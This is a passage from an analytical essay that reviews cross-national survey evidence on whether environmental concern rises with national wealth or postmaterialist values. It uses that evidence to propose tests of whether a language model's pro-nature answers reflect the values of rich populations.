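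China is the hardest case for the theory. Using World Values Survey data from 2007, Citro found that Chinese respondents were less postmaterialist than Germans or Japanese but more willing to bear costs for the environment. Within China, postmaterialism had no significant relationship with this willingness after controlling for age, income, education and occupation. Although the comparison between countries seems to fit the pollution path, Citro concludes that pollution may not explain the willingness either. Another national survey from 2007, which Citro cites, found that people were generally content with their local environment despite living in some of the world's most polluted cities. Citro's paper is a single analysis in a student journal, and other work found signs of greater concern in the parts of China where one would expect more pollution.

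In *How do Chinese citizens perceive environmental protection?*, Chai found no clear relationship between environmental concern and age, education or income in surveys from 2005 to 2022. Inglehart's theory predicts a generation gap, and China seems a likely place to find one because decades of fast growth gave young people far more secure childhoods than their grandparents had.

Nwokora and Stenner tested the role of childhood more directly in an 80-country analysis, which they summarize in Dialogue Earth's *Wealth is poor predictor of green values*. They found that high environmental concern was associated with childhood poverty rather than childhood prosperity. In Germany, once a model case for the theory, concern fell by around 15 percent over the period they studied, even though Germans remained strongly postmaterialist on other measures.

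So the two-path account can be tested, and the half about values looks weak outside rich countries. The inheritance explanation could still hold, because if models learned mostly from text written in rich countries, their pro-nature values could come from postmaterialists there even if Chinese environmentalism has quite different causes. But the explanation fails if postmaterialism and environmentalism aren't linked in rich countries, so the German case matters more for models than the Chinese one. And if people in poor countries are just as concerned about nature, a pro-nature answer alone can't identify whose values a model has.

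### What a model with rich people's values would answer

The theory makes two fairly specific predictions about a model that inherited the values of rich populations.

If a model inherited the values of rich populations, it should choose more say in government and free speech on the four-item index about as often as people in rich countries do, which is not every time. Even when American postmaterialists outnumbered materialists by 2.5 to 1, many Americans were still materialists or had mixed priorities. A model that chose the postmaterialist pair in 100 runs out of 100 would be more postmaterialist than any national population, and might resemble a narrower group, such as young graduates who write a lot online. A model that chose order and stable prices but gave pro-nature answers about forests would count against the inheritance explanation, because it would have the concern for nature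 without the values that supposedly produce it.

The model should also care more about distant nature than about local water, soil and air. In the fisheries office's case, it would give a lot of weight to the bay's rare species and the ocean as a whole, but less weight than the families would to the sewage that makes their children ill. Researchers could check this with the ISSP danger ratings, which use the same scale for climate change and local threats such as river pollution. They could subtract a model's average rating for the local threats from its rating for climate change, do the same for each country's respondents, and see which countries the model resembles.

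Such a test needs to specify a place, because a model has no home town and no environmental problem is local to it. The prompt might describe a town with contaminated wells and ask how to divide a budget between cleaning them and protecting a remote reef. Almost any sensible adviser would give the wells something, so the test should compare the model's split with the one residents would choose.

These are the possible combinations of results:

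| Answers on the four goals | Stronger concern for | How it bears on inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly postmaterialist | Distant nature | Fits inheritance from rich populations |
| Mostly postmaterialist | Local water, soil and air | Fits the values, but the concern needs another source |
| Mostly materialist or mixed | Distant nature | Suggests another source, such as scientific writing or a developer's rules |
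| Mostly materialist or mixed | Local water, soil and air | Closer to Inglehart's picture of poor, polluted countries |

Even the result in the first row would leave some doubt. A developer that trained its model to respect free expression and people's right to run their own lives would probably raise its score on the index, whatever the training text contained. The preference for distant nature also isn't unique to Inglehart's theory, because Franzen and Meyer derive something similar from the prosperity hypothesis. As rich countries clean up their own air and water, willingness to pay for further local improvements may fall, while willingness to pay for cuts in carbon dioxide should keep rising with income. A model that copied a rich population would pick up both its postmaterialism and its concern for distant nature, even if the concern came from the population's income rather than its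 postmaterialism.

Researchers could ask a model about the four goals and about the environment in the same conversation, repeat this many times with the same stated income, and check whether the runs with more postmaterialist answers also have more pro-environment ones. The central claim of the postmaterialism thesis is that this link exists in people. The test only works if the answers vary, but in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* every model gave a "high concern" answer about climate change all 100 times.

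## Surveys that found strong concern in poorer countries

Inglehart attributed high support for environmental protection in some poor countries to pollution. Other researchers thought there were too many such countries to treat as exceptions. They argued that concern for nature doesn't depend on national wealth, a view called the globalization thesis.

### The Health of the Planet survey

Much of the early evidence for this view came from a survey that Gallup ran in 24 countries in early 1992, a few months before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The sociologist Riley Dunlap published results from it with George and Alec Gallup in 1993. Interviewers questioned people face to face at home, so respondents did not need to be able to read. The archive entry for the data, Gallup International Institute's *Health of the planet survey* (2010), gives national samples of mostly 1,000 to 1,500 people,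 enough for a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. India's sample was nearly 5,000, but it included too few rural people, so the Indian figures may not hold for the whole country.

Gallup asked how serious people thought environmental problems were and whether they supported protecting the environment. Dunlap and his colleague Angela Mertig correlated countries' answers with their national income per person. A correlation of +1 would mean that concern rises in a straight line as income rises, and −1 that it falls in a straight line. With only 24 countries, a correlation between about −0.4 and +0.4 could easily be due to chance.

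The correlations varied a lot between questions, and many were negative. People in poorer countries were more likely to see environmental problems as a serious threat. People in both North and South also said they would pay more for goods to protect the environment. In *'We Are Worried'*, an editorial for the conservation group WWF, which co-sponsored the survey, Weber (1992) called this perhaps the most surprising finding.

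Brechin and Kempton (1994), in *Global Environmentalism*, used results like these to challenge Inglehart directly. They cited opinion surveys and the many grassroots environmental organizations in developing countries. They concluded that environmental concern was not simply the product of a shift to postmaterialist values, and proposed five other possible explanations for it in poor countries.

They also noticed that people's willingness to contribute depends on whether they are asked for time or money. In a Harris survey of several countries, people in poor nations were significantly more willing than those in rich ones to give their time to protect the environment, but less willing to pay higher taxes. Someone who earns very little may find it easier to spend a Saturday clearing a ditch than to give up a day's wages. A survey that measures commitment only in money will make richer people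 look more committed.

Kidd and Lee objected that the data behind this challenge included no measure of postmaterialism. That is a fair criticism of Brechin and Kempton's conclusion about values, but it doesn't affect the finding that people in poor countries were concerned about the environment.

### Different questions, different rankings

In 2008, Dunlap and Richard York compared the Gallup survey with three waves of the World Values Survey, including the one Inglehart had used. They found that Inglehart's four statements didn't measure a single thing. Across more than 40,000 people, willingness to give up income or pay more tax was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with seeing environmental problems as serious. Among countries' average scores, Inglehart's index correlated at 0.73 with willingness to pay, but only 0.37 with perceived seriousness and −0.20 with approval of the ecology movement.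 A ranking of countries by worry would therefore have differed considerably from Inglehart's.

Once Dunlap and York measured the parts separately, none of them rose consistently with national wealth in any of the three waves. This was true even of willingness to pay, where rich countries ought to do best. (Surveys by ISSP have given a different answer on willingness to pay, and Franzen and Meyer reached the opposite conclusion from them.)

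Dunlap and York also disputed the postmaterialism thesis's assumption that people start to want a healthy environment once they have met their material needs. Dirty water and exhausted soil make people ill and reduce their harvests, so protecting the environment is often a material need itself. Inglehart accepts this for poor countries in his pollution path, so the remaining disagreement is about rich ones. If Germans worry about pesticides and heatwaves because they fear for their health, postmaterialist values explain much less of their concern.

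The relationship between national wealth and concern about climate change depends on how surveys word the question. Sandvik (2008), in *Public concern over global warming correlates negatively with national wealth*, compared 46 countries and found that people in richer countries were less concerned. Lo and Chow, in *The Relationship between Climate Change Concern and National Wealth*, compared answers to two questions from ISSP's 2010 survey across 33 countries. People chose their country's most important environmental problem from a list of nine in one question and rated how dangerous climate change was in the other. Those in richer countries were more likely to choose climate change as the top problem (a correlation of about 0.6) but rated it as less dangerous. The two answers had no significant relationship across countries.

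These results can be reconciled because choosing a top problem is a relative judgement. A country that has already cleaned up its rivers has fewer environmental problems that could rank above climate change. Lo and Chow also found that people rated climate change as less dangerous in countries that were better prepared for it, which makes sense if the danger to them is smaller. A Norwegian can consistently think that climate change is Norway's biggest environmental problem and that Norway will cope with it.

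This can mislead anyone comparing a model with national populations. If a model named climate change as the most important environmental problem and also rated it as extremely dangerous, its first answer would resemble those from rich countries and its second those from poorer ones. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could conclude that the model had learned the values of either group, depending on which question they chose.

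### Does concern grow when a country gets richer?

The comparisons so far are between rich and poor countries at a single point in time. Fairbrother (2013), in *Rich People, Poor People, and Environmental Concern*, also looked at how concern changed as countries' economies developed, using more than a decade of data from the World Values Survey. The data covered 78 nations, according to the University of Bristol's *Environmentalism is not about being rich or poor*.

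Environmental concern was generally higher in poorer countries. The difference was large for local water and air quality but small for global issues such as biodiversity and climate change. Over time, economic development was unrelated to willingness to pay for environmental protection. Within countries, richer people were slightly more willing to pay, but on some other questions income made no significant difference.

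Change over time is a stronger test because countries differ in so many ways besides income. One may have an old conservation movement or teach ecology in primary school. People in another may simply be readier to call things "very serious". Suppose that concern in country *i* and year *t* is

concern = *a*ᵢ + *b* × ln(income) + *d*ₜ

where *a*ᵢ covers everything lasting about the country, and *d*ₜ covers anything that affects all countries at once, such as news of a nuclear accident. In a single survey, a researcher can't tell a large *b* from a tendency for rich countries to have a high *a*ᵢ. Subtracting an earlier survey from a later one removes *a*ᵢ:

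change in concern = *b* × (change in ln(income)) + (change in *d*)

In an invented example, country A has an average income of 40,000 euros and a concern score of 60, and country B has an average income of 10,000 euros and a score of 50. B's income would have to double twice to match A's, so if income explains the 10-point gap, each doubling adds 5 points. If B's income doubles over the next decade while A's stays the same, the gap should shrink to 5 points. If the gap doesn't shrink, it probably came from some other difference between the two countries.

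Fairbrother's result counts against the prosperity hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence against the postmaterialism thesis, because generational replacement takes decades. If growth raised the share of postmaterialists by 5 points in a decade, and they were 20 points more willing to pay than everyone else, average willingness would rise by only 1 point. That is too small to see in any one country's survey and might be hard to detect even across dozens. Nwokora and Stenner's finding about childhood poverty tests the slow mechanism more directly, and it also counts against Inglehart's thesis.

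But another of Fairbrother's results supports part of the theory. People's environmental attitudes were more closely tied to their basic values about financial security, stability, freedom and self-expression than to their incomes. Those are roughly the priorities that Inglehart's four goals measure. So postmaterialists may be greener than their neighbours, as Kidd and Lee found, even though rich countries are no greener than poor ones. In that case a model could have learned its concern for nature from postmaterialists without its answers matching those of any rich population.

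### Defending a livelihood

Survey averages give little information about what people want to protect, or why. The historian Ramachandra Guha and the economist Joan Martinez-Alier studied conflicts in which poor people defended the forests, land and water they relied on for their livelihoods. They called this the "environmentalism of the poor", which is also the subject of the first chapter of their book *Varieties of Environmentalism* (1997). EnvJustice's *Environmentalism of the poor* (2012) describes such movements as resistance to the rich and powerful taking a disproportionate share of natural resources. On this view, the common claim that poverty causes environmental damage is often wrong, because the poor are trying to stop damage that others profit from.

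The best-known case is the Chipko movement in the Indian Himalayas in the 1970s. The Breakthrough Institute's *The New India Versus the Global Green Brahmins* recounts how dozens of women ran to confront loggers who had come for the forest near the village of Reni, and stopped the felling. "Chipko" comes from a Hindi verb meaning "to stick". The movement helped popularize the term "tree hugger", although accounts differ on whether the women of Reni hugged any trees.

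The hill villagers had practical reasons to keep the forest. It gave them firewood and animal fodder, and its roots held the slopes above their houses. They didn't object to all tree cutting. One of the movement's first protests, in 1973, began after the forest department refused villagers some ash trees for making farm tools and allotted ash trees to a sporting-goods company instead.

Martinez-Alier, in *Environmentalism(s)*, distinguishes a "cult of wilderness" from a second current concerned with using resources efficiently and a third that combines environmental justice with the environmentalism of the poor. The women of Reni wanted to go on using the forest, whereas someone who values wilderness for itself may want a forest with nobody in it. Both would oppose the loggers and tell a pollster that protecting the forest was very important, but they would disagree about a national park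 that kept villagers out.

The fisheries office faces the same choice. It could close half the bay to everyone, or ban industrial trawlers and let the families set limits for their own boats. A model that prefers the closure is closer to the wilderness tradition, while one that prefers the trawler ban is closer to the environmentalism of the poor. This choice could reveal more about where a model's values come from than asking how much it cares about the ocean. The two options would need equal ecological benefits, since otherwise a model might choose the closure because it works better.

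Writers can also reinterpret poor people's movements. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Western environmentalists came to see the Chipko movement as a symbol of poor women standing up for nature, while it reminded many of India's elites of ancient spiritual customs. A model trained on such accounts could give many details about Chipko but leave out that the villagers wanted to use the trees.

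### Who would give 1 percent of their income?

The largest recent survey of willingness to pay for climate action is the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Peter Andre and colleagues published the results in 2024, based on interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1 percent of their monthly income to fight global warming, and 69 percent said yes.

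People in richer countries were less willing. The average in the richest fifth of countries was 62 percent, Andre and colleagues told Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*. Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) reports that 83 percent of people in Bangladesh said yes, compared with 48 percent in both the United Kingdom and the United States. Willingness was also higher in hotter countries and in those more vulnerable to climate change.

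Asking for a share of income makes the comparison fairer than asking for a fixed sum. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, giving up 1 percent of income lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount, because ln(income) − ln(0.99 × income) is about 0.01 at any income. The loss is probably larger for people close to subsistence, since they may have to spend less on food or medicine.

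Rich people can be willing to pay more money while making a smaller sacrifice. Suppose one person earns 50,000 euros a year and would give 0.5 percent of it, while another earns 2,500 euros and would give 2 percent. The first offers 250 euros and the second only 50, even though the second is giving four times as large a share of their income. Choice experiments like those Jaung collected measure willingness to pay in money. A higher price for nature in a rich country therefore doesn't show that its people care more, and a model that learned to give similar prices may be reflecting their incomes.

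Andre and colleagues suggest two reasons why people in rich countries are less willing. People there may expect moving away from fossil fuels to be expensive and to disrupt their lives. They may also feel less threatened, because their countries can better afford to cope with a hotter climate. Both explanations could be true even if people in rich countries had the same basic values as people in Bangladesh.

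Newer data on worry complicate the picture. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports on more than 143,000 interviews that Gallup conducted in 140 countries during 2025. People said how serious a threat climate change would be to their own country over the next 20 years:

| Country income group | Very serious (%) | Somewhat serious (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 20 | 67 |
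| Lower-middle | 40 | 31 | 71 |
| Upper-middle | 36 | 43 | 79 |
| High | 49 | 30 | 79 |

"Very serious" answers are most common in the richest and poorest groups and least common in between. The share of people expressing either level of concern rises with income and then levels off. Some of this rise may come from awareness, since people who answer "don't know", 11 percent of respondents worldwide, count as unconcerned. In the high-income group, "very serious" answers fell from 54 percent in 2019 to 49 percent. In upper-middle-income countries, overall concern rose over the same period, largely because of China, although Gallup's switch to online interviews there makes the trend less certain.

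People in rich countries are now the most likely to be very worried, but they are relatively unwilling to give 1 percent of their income. This is almost the reverse of what Lo and Chow found on danger, and of the usual expectation that rich people pay more readily and worry less. The surveys cover different countries and ask different questions, so the reversal may not reflect a real change. It is still a reason for caution about treating any one pattern as characteristic of rich populations.

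*Global Commons Survey 2024*, which Ipsos conducted for two environmental groups, asked people in 22 countries about nature more broadly, not just climate change. In Earth4All's *Global Commons Survey 2024 USA Country Deck* (2024), Mexico and Indonesia have the highest shares of people who are at least somewhat worried about the state of nature we will leave to future generations, at 97 and 95 percent. The United States (80 percent), Sweden (76 percent) and Saudi Arabia (63 percent) have the lowest. Inglehart could explain Saudi Arabia, like Kuwait, as a rich country that isn't especially postmaterialist. Sweden is much harder to explain, because its people are among the world's most committed to self-expression values. But worry was so common almost everywhere that the question doesn't distinguish well between most countries.

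### Bad conditions and cheap answers

Those who link environmental concern to wealth can reply that people in poor countries rate environmental problems as very serious more because of local conditions than because of their values. Fairbrother's results fit this explanation well, since the gap between poor and rich countries was largest for local air and water.

The reply explains less of the concern about global problems. If rich populations cared more about distant nature, they should be clearly more concerned than poor ones about biodiversity and climate change, but Fairbrother found only small differences. Poor countries face greater danger from climate change, which may raise their concern about it and could explain some of the willingness to give 1 percent. That danger is a weaker explanation for concern about species that most people never see.

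Bad conditions don't reliably produce worry, either. Gallup's *About Half of World's Population Worried by Air Pollution* looked at the 14 countries in its 2025 poll with the most polluted air, all at least 35 times over the World Health Organization's limits for harmful particles. In all but Bangladesh, Nepal and Chad, most people said they were not worried that the air would seriously harm them. Clean air does seem to reassure people, as more than 80 percent were unworried in Sweden, Finland and Norway. Gallup suggests that people in polluted places may not know how harmful the air is, or may have resigned themselves to it.

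A second reply is that people can express concern without making any sacrifice. Our World in Data notes that, on the 1 percent question, saying you would give up income is different from doing it. In 1992, Weber reported that food-industry executives had told WWF that what people bought did not match what they said about packaging.

This undermines the comparison between countries only if people in poor ones exaggerate more. They may, for example if they are more inclined to agree with an interviewer, but people in rich countries also overstate what they would pay. Some people in poor countries have also risked harm to protect forests. The women of Reni confronted loggers, and Chico Mendes, who led rubber tappers defending their part of the Amazon against ranchers, was murdered in 1988. These cases show that some poor people are strongly concerned, but activists are unusual anywhere, so the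 cases can't show how common such concern is.

Survey questions that state a trade-off partly address this problem. Kaya (2026), in *Environment or economy?*, analysed answers from 66 countries to the World Values Survey question that sets the environment against growth and jobs. In Bangladesh, 48 percent of people put the environment first, compared with 68 percent in Great Britain and 59 percent in the United States, although Bangladesh had been far ahead of both on the 1 percent question. Jobs are a more immediate worry in poor countries, so the same answer implies a bigger sacrifice there.

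Kaya found that people in richer countries were more likely to prioritize the environment, as the prosperity hypothesis predicts. Among countries with the same carbon emissions per person, an increase of one standard deviation in (logged) income per person raised the odds of choosing the environment by about 25 percent, enough to move a country from 50 to 55 percent. Without the adjustment for emissions, the difference between rich and poor countries is probably smaller, because richer countries usually emit more and people in high-emission countries gave the environment less priority. Individuals with higher incomes were slightly less likely to choose the environment.

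National income also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Egypt and Tunisia ranked lowest, with 37 percent choosing the environment, but Indonesia (78 percent), Bolivia (75 percent) and Vietnam (73 percent) all ranked above Germany (70 percent).

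## Surveys in which concern rises with national wealth

Since 1993, the ISSP has repeatedly asked people in dozens of countries the same nine questions about the environment, and richer populations have scored higher on concern. This is the best evidence for the prosperity hypothesis, that demand for environmental quality rises with income. It also seems to contradict the surveys in which people in poorer countries were more worried about the environment and more willing to give up 1 percent of their income.

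### Nine questions, mostly about money

Franzen and Meyer scored each answer from 1 to 5 and added up the scores, so their index runs from 9 to 45. This table gives the percentage of people who chose a green answer to each question in the 2020 survey, as Franzen and Bahr report it:

| Question or statement | Green answer | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a lower standard of living for the environment | Willing | 35 | 33 | 59 |
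| Paying much higher prices | Willing | 42 | 48 | 48 |
| Paying much higher taxes | Willing | 34 | 27 | 25 |
| I do the right thing for the environment even if it costs me money or time | Agree | 53 | 47 | 61 |
| We worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs | Disagree | 49 | 53 | 57 |
| People worry too much about progress harming the environment | Disagree | 50 | 53 | 57 |
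| Someone like me can't do much about the environment | Disagree | 50 | 47 | 69 |
| Science will solve the problems without much change in how we live | Disagree | 51 | 74 | 61 |
| The country needs economic growth to protect the environment | Disagree | 20 | 10 | 40 |

The first four questions are about sacrifice, and two of the others are about prices, jobs or growth. Someone in a poor country who thinks growth would pay for sewers loses points for saying so, even though they may well be right. None of the nine questions is about how serious or dangerous environmental problems are, a topic on which people in poorer countries have often scored highest.

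In 2000, the average score ranged from 22.9 in Bulgaria to 30.6 in Switzerland. Across the 26 countries, the correlation with income per person (adjusted for purchasing power) was 0.80, so income accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in national averages. There were some exceptions. The Philippines was the poorest country in the survey but scored higher than Portugal, which was more than four times as rich.

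### Wealth explains countries better than people

A correlation between national averages doesn't show why the averages differ. Swiss people might score higher because they have more schooling, because more of them are postmaterialists, or because living in a rich country makes everyone greener, including its poorer residents. Franzen and Meyer tried to separate these possibilities with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of people's own characteristics and of their country together. In simplified form:

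person's score = country's baseline + effects of the person's income, values, education and age + remainder

country's baseline = constant + *b* × (national income per person) + effects of other national conditions + remainder

Here *b* compares similar people in richer and poorer countries. These are the main estimates, in points on the index:

| Difference | 1993 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| National income higher by $1,000 per person | +0.20 | +0.12 |
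| One more postmaterialist goal among a person's two priorities | +1.25 | +1.19 |
| Household income one standard deviation above the national average | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| One more year of education | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Ten years older | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Share of postmaterialists in the country higher by 10 percentage points | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.58 (not significant) |

In a second version, the researchers dropped the national conditions that had no significant effect and allowed some of the other effects to be nonlinear. The effect of national income was then 0.24 points in 1993 and 0.16 in 2000, and each postmaterialist goal added about one point. Income inequality, population density and the share of people living in cities made no significant difference. Measured environmental quality, which they could test only for 2000, also made no significant difference. This fits poorly with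 Inglehart's idea that pollution creates concern in poor countries, although people who thought environmental threats were more dangerous scored higher.

The prosperity hypothesis explains the differences between countries better than postmaterialism does. National income in 2000 ranged from about $3,900 per person in the Philippines to $35,100 in Norway. At 0.12 points per $1,000, that gap corresponds to 3.8 points. The share of people who named at least one postmaterialist goal ranged from 38 to 85 percent. At 1.2 points per goal, going from the lowest share to the highest would raise a country's average by only about 0.6 points, or somewhat more if many of the additional postmaterialists named two goals.

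Within countries, values matter more than income. Someone who names both postmaterialist goals scores about 2.4 points higher than a compatriot who names neither, whereas a household income one standard deviation above average adds only about 0.4 points. Postmaterialists are greener than their compatriots, as Inglehart argued, but rich countries don't have enough of them to explain why those countries score so much higher.

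The result for the national share of postmaterialists is weaker evidence against Inglehart than it first appears. The model already controls for each person's own values, so the result shows only whether living among postmaterialists also makes people greener. The 2000 estimate is also imprecise, at 0.058 points per percentage point with a standard error of 0.036. The true effect could easily be zero, but an effect of 0.058 would put the most postmaterialist country 2.8 points above the least. The 1993 estimate was a third as large.

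The inheritance explanation depends on a link between postmaterialism and concern in rich countries. In the 2000 data, this link was stronger in richer countries, with each postmaterialist goal adding an extra 0.36 points to concern for every $10,000 of national income. Franzen and Meyer did not find this pattern in the 1993 data and warn that it may not be robust.

Differences between people in the same country account for 85 percent of the variation in the index. Americans averaged 28.0 in 2000 and Germans 27.2, but scores in both countries had a standard deviation of more than 5 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would outscore a randomly chosen American about 46 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well above the average German and still give answers that millions of Germans would give.

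### Richer over time, but no greener

The link between wealth and concern persisted in the 2020 survey, where Franzen and Bahr found a correlation of 0.75 between concern and national income across 29 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 18 percent of the variation in concern. Switzerland again came first, with 61.8 on an index rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and Thailand and Slovakia came last, with 40.4. Slovakia is far richer than India or China, which both scored above 50, so wealth is not the only factor. Like Slovakia, several other low scorers, such as Russia, Hungary and Lithuania, have a communist past.

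Household income had almost no effect on concern by 2020. An income one standard deviation above the national average raised concern by only 0.02 standard deviations, compared with roughly 0.08 in 2000. Part of the drop may be because the newer analysis controls for more variables, such as trust in science. Still, the prosperity hypothesis is about what people can afford, so income ought to matter within countries too.

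The hypothesis also predicts that concern will rise as a country gets richer, but it mostly hasn't. Between 1993 and 2000, real income per person grew by about a fifth on average in the countries Franzen and Meyer studied. Their estimates imply that this growth should have raised the index by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the average fell by one point among countries surveyed in both years. It fell significantly in eight countries with growing economies, including Switzerland, Norway and the United States. It rose significantly only in Ireland, by 2.5 points, where income per person had grown by 74 percent.

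The longer record is similar. On the rescaled index, average concern was 52.7 in 1993, 51.0 in 2000, 48.5 in 2010 and 51.9 in 2020. Franzen and Bahr suggest that concern may have reached its maximum in most countries by 1993, or that the financial crisis and then the pandemic distracted people. The first explanation seems unlikely because the averages are close to the middle of the scale. Fairbrother's 2013 study, which used different surveys, also found no link between economic growth and willingness to pay.

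The second suggestion has more support. *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection* (Kenny, 2019) compared World Values Survey answers from before and after the 2008 recession in 21 countries, on whether to prioritise the environment or growth and jobs. The share who chose the environment fell from 66 to 38 percent in Spain but went up from 42 to 55 percent in Germany, where unemployment did not rise.

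Kenny found that unemployment predicted these changes well. With unemployment at 3.5 percent, the estimated chance that someone would put the environment first was 62 percent. At 12.5 percent unemployment, it was 45 percent. Once the analysis included unemployment, neither national income per person nor household income had a significant effect. (The question itself mentions losing jobs, which may make it unusually sensitive to unemployment.)

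Fear of losing work is closer to Inglehart's idea of insecurity than to the prosperity hypothesis. But Inglehart expected childhood security to matter most, and these answers changed within a few years in populations made up mostly of the same adults. The timing of a survey also affects comparisons with AI models. A model that put the environment first half the time would have looked less green than Spaniards before the recession and greener than them afterwards.

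### Why other surveys point the other way

Whiteley, in *The climate change trap*, analysed the same World Values Survey question for 2017–2022, with nearly 88,000 respondents in almost 60 countries. Overall, 57 percent put the environment first and 40 percent chose growth and jobs. People in poorer countries were more likely to choose growth, but the correlation was only −0.35. That makes five results to compare:

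| Measure | Source | Countries | People in richer countries are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSP nine-question index, 2000 | Franzen and Meyer | 26 | Greener (correlation 0.80) |
| The same index, 2020 | Franzen and Bahr | 29 | Greener (0.75) |
| Environment or growth and jobs, 2017–2022 | Whiteley | Almost 60 | Somewhat greener (0.35) |
| Danger of climate change, ISSP 2010 | Lo and Chow | 33 | Less concerned |
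| Giving 1 percent of income for the climate | Andre and colleagues | 125 | Less willing |

The fourth row comes from the same survey programme as the first two and covers a fairly similar mix of countries, so the choice of countries can't fully explain the difference. People in richer countries are more willing to accept sacrifices that ISSP describes in general terms, but they rate climate change as less dangerous.

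Many of the researchers who found more concern in poor countries count a high danger rating as concern. Franzen and Meyer instead treat it as a possible cause of concern and hold it constant. In their model, raising the ratings of all six threats in the questionnaire from "somewhat" to "very" dangerous adds about 2 points to a person's score on the index. If people in poorer countries give higher danger ratings, *b* leaves out the part of their concern that those ratings reflect. This adjustment can't explain the whole effect of wealth, however, because the correlation of 0.80 was calculated without it.

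The size of the effect still depends on which countries are surveyed. Two-thirds of the countries in the 2000 survey belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and Franzen and Meyer warn against generalizing from them. *The Effects of Social Protection and Social Cohesion*, a study of support for climate policy, used data from the 2010 survey for 34 countries, of which ten were middle-income and none were low-income. ISSP therefore provides little evidence about the poorest populations, where people may depend most directly on forests, soil and fish.

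The wealth effect also depends on the type of sacrifice a survey asks about. If a policy costs every household 200 euros a year, and well-being again rises with the logarithm of income, well-being falls by about 0.005 for a household on 40,000 euros and by about 0.05, ten times as much, for one on 4,000 euros. ISSP doesn't specify an amount, but "much higher prices" for food and fuel would also hurt poor households more, because they spend more of their income on both. Asking about 1 percent of income instead removes much of this difference, and the wealth effect then reverses.

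The ISSP results therefore support the prosperity hypothesis as a claim about demand for environmental protection. Richer populations are more willing to pay for it, but that doesn't mean they value nature more.

These results also don't show how poor individuals answered, because the correlation compares only national averages. Whiteley nonetheless describes the people who chose growth as mostly poor people in developing countries. Kaya's analysis of the same question found that individuals with higher incomes were slightly less likely to choose the environment. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and Franzen and Meyer use a multilevel model partly to avoid it.

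### Trust in whoever collects the money

People may also refuse to pay because they expect someone to waste the money. Fairbrother (2016), in *Trust and Public Support for Environmental Protection in Diverse National Contexts*, started from a puzzle in ISSP's 2010 data. People most often rated their concern about the environment as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their most common answer about paying much higher taxes to protect it was "very unwilling".

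Environmental protection is a public good, so one person's sacrifice achieves little unless others make one too. Someone who pays a pollution tax needs to trust that other people will not evade it and that officials will enforce it fairly and spend the money as promised. A person who doubts this can be very worried about pollution and still sensibly vote against the tax.

Fairbrother tested this explanation on about 45,000 people in 32 countries. He put the influences on willingness to pay higher taxes on a common scale. Among individuals, the effect was 0.22 for concern, 0.15 for political trust, 0.11 for education, 0.07 for postmaterialist values and 0.06 for income. Between countries, political trust (0.12) mattered about as much as national income (0.11). People with more political trust were, if anything, slightly less concerned.

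National wealth was related to willingness to pay, but it made no clear difference on three of four measures of concern from ISSP and a 47-country Pew survey. Fairbrother objects to combining concern and willingness to pay in a single index, as Franzen and Vogl did with the 2010 data, because the two have different causes. Franzen and Meyer partly answer this objection, since they got similar results when they analysed the sacrifice questions separately from the rest. But the remaining five questions, which are about jobs, growth, science and personal influence, don't measure how serious people think environmental problems are, so both findings can be correct.

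Even willingness to pay depends on the method of payment. People in richer countries were more willing to pay both higher prices and higher taxes. But when Fairbrother compared people who were equally willing to pay higher prices, those in richer countries were less willing to pay higher taxes.

In the fisheries example, the families might reject the closure because they expect the office to let trawlers in at night. Unless the prompt mentions bribes or weak patrols, the model may answer as if everyone will obey the rule. A researcher could test this by stating in the prompt how well the office enforced its last closure and checking whether the model still recommends a new one.

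### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

All of these comparisons assume that people in different countries understand and use the questions in the same way. Researchers call this measurement equivalence or invariance. Suppose a person's answer to a question in country *c* is

answer = *a*_c + *b*_c × (willingness to sacrifice) + random error

If *b* is the same everywhere, the questions have metric invariance, meaning that a given increase in willingness changes answers by the same amount in every country. Comparing national averages also requires *a* to be the same everywhere, which is called scalar invariance. If "much higher prices" sounds milder in one country's language, *a* will be higher there, and people will seem more willing than they are.

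In *Approximate Measurement Invariance of Willingness to Sacrifice for the Environment*, Arts, Fang and colleagues examined the 2010 ISSP questions in 30 countries. Mayerl and Best had already tested these questions together with those on environmental attitudes and found metric but not scalar invariance. Arts and colleagues repeated that test and got the same result.

Translation differences weaken comparisons between countries more than comparisons within them. If a translation added 0.3 points to each of the three questions on willingness to sacrifice, a country would gain 0.9 points on Franzen and Meyer's index, as much as they attribute to an extra $7,500 of national income in 2000. But the finding that postmaterialists score higher than their compatriots would still hold, because both groups read the same translation. Random differences in wording would also tend to hide a link with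 wealth, and a distortion would create a false link only if it varied with national income.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer says, could make people in poorer countries seem more willing to pay for environmental protection than they are. *Pitfalls of International Comparative Research* (2011) reports that people in poorer countries in Asia and Eastern Europe agree more readily than people in richer Western ones. It argues that this is why the World Values Survey seemed to show more willingness to pay in poorer countries. That survey asks people to respond to statements such as "I would give part of my income", so people who tend to agree appear willing to pay. After adjusting for acquiescence, the study found that richer populations were more willing to pay, as in the ISSP. Acquiescence may also have raised the number of people in poorer countries who said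 they would give 1 percent of their income.

Acquiescence could distort ISSP's index in the opposite direction. Disagreeing is the green answer on five of the nine questions, so someone who agrees with everything loses points. Franzen and Bahr found that their results also held for the four sacrifice questions alone, where agreeing or being willing counts as green. Acquiescence therefore probably isn't why richer countries score higher on ISSP.

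Another check is whether a person's answers fit together. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this, is close to 1 when people who give a green answer to one question tend to give green answers to the others. For *k* questions with similar spreads and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

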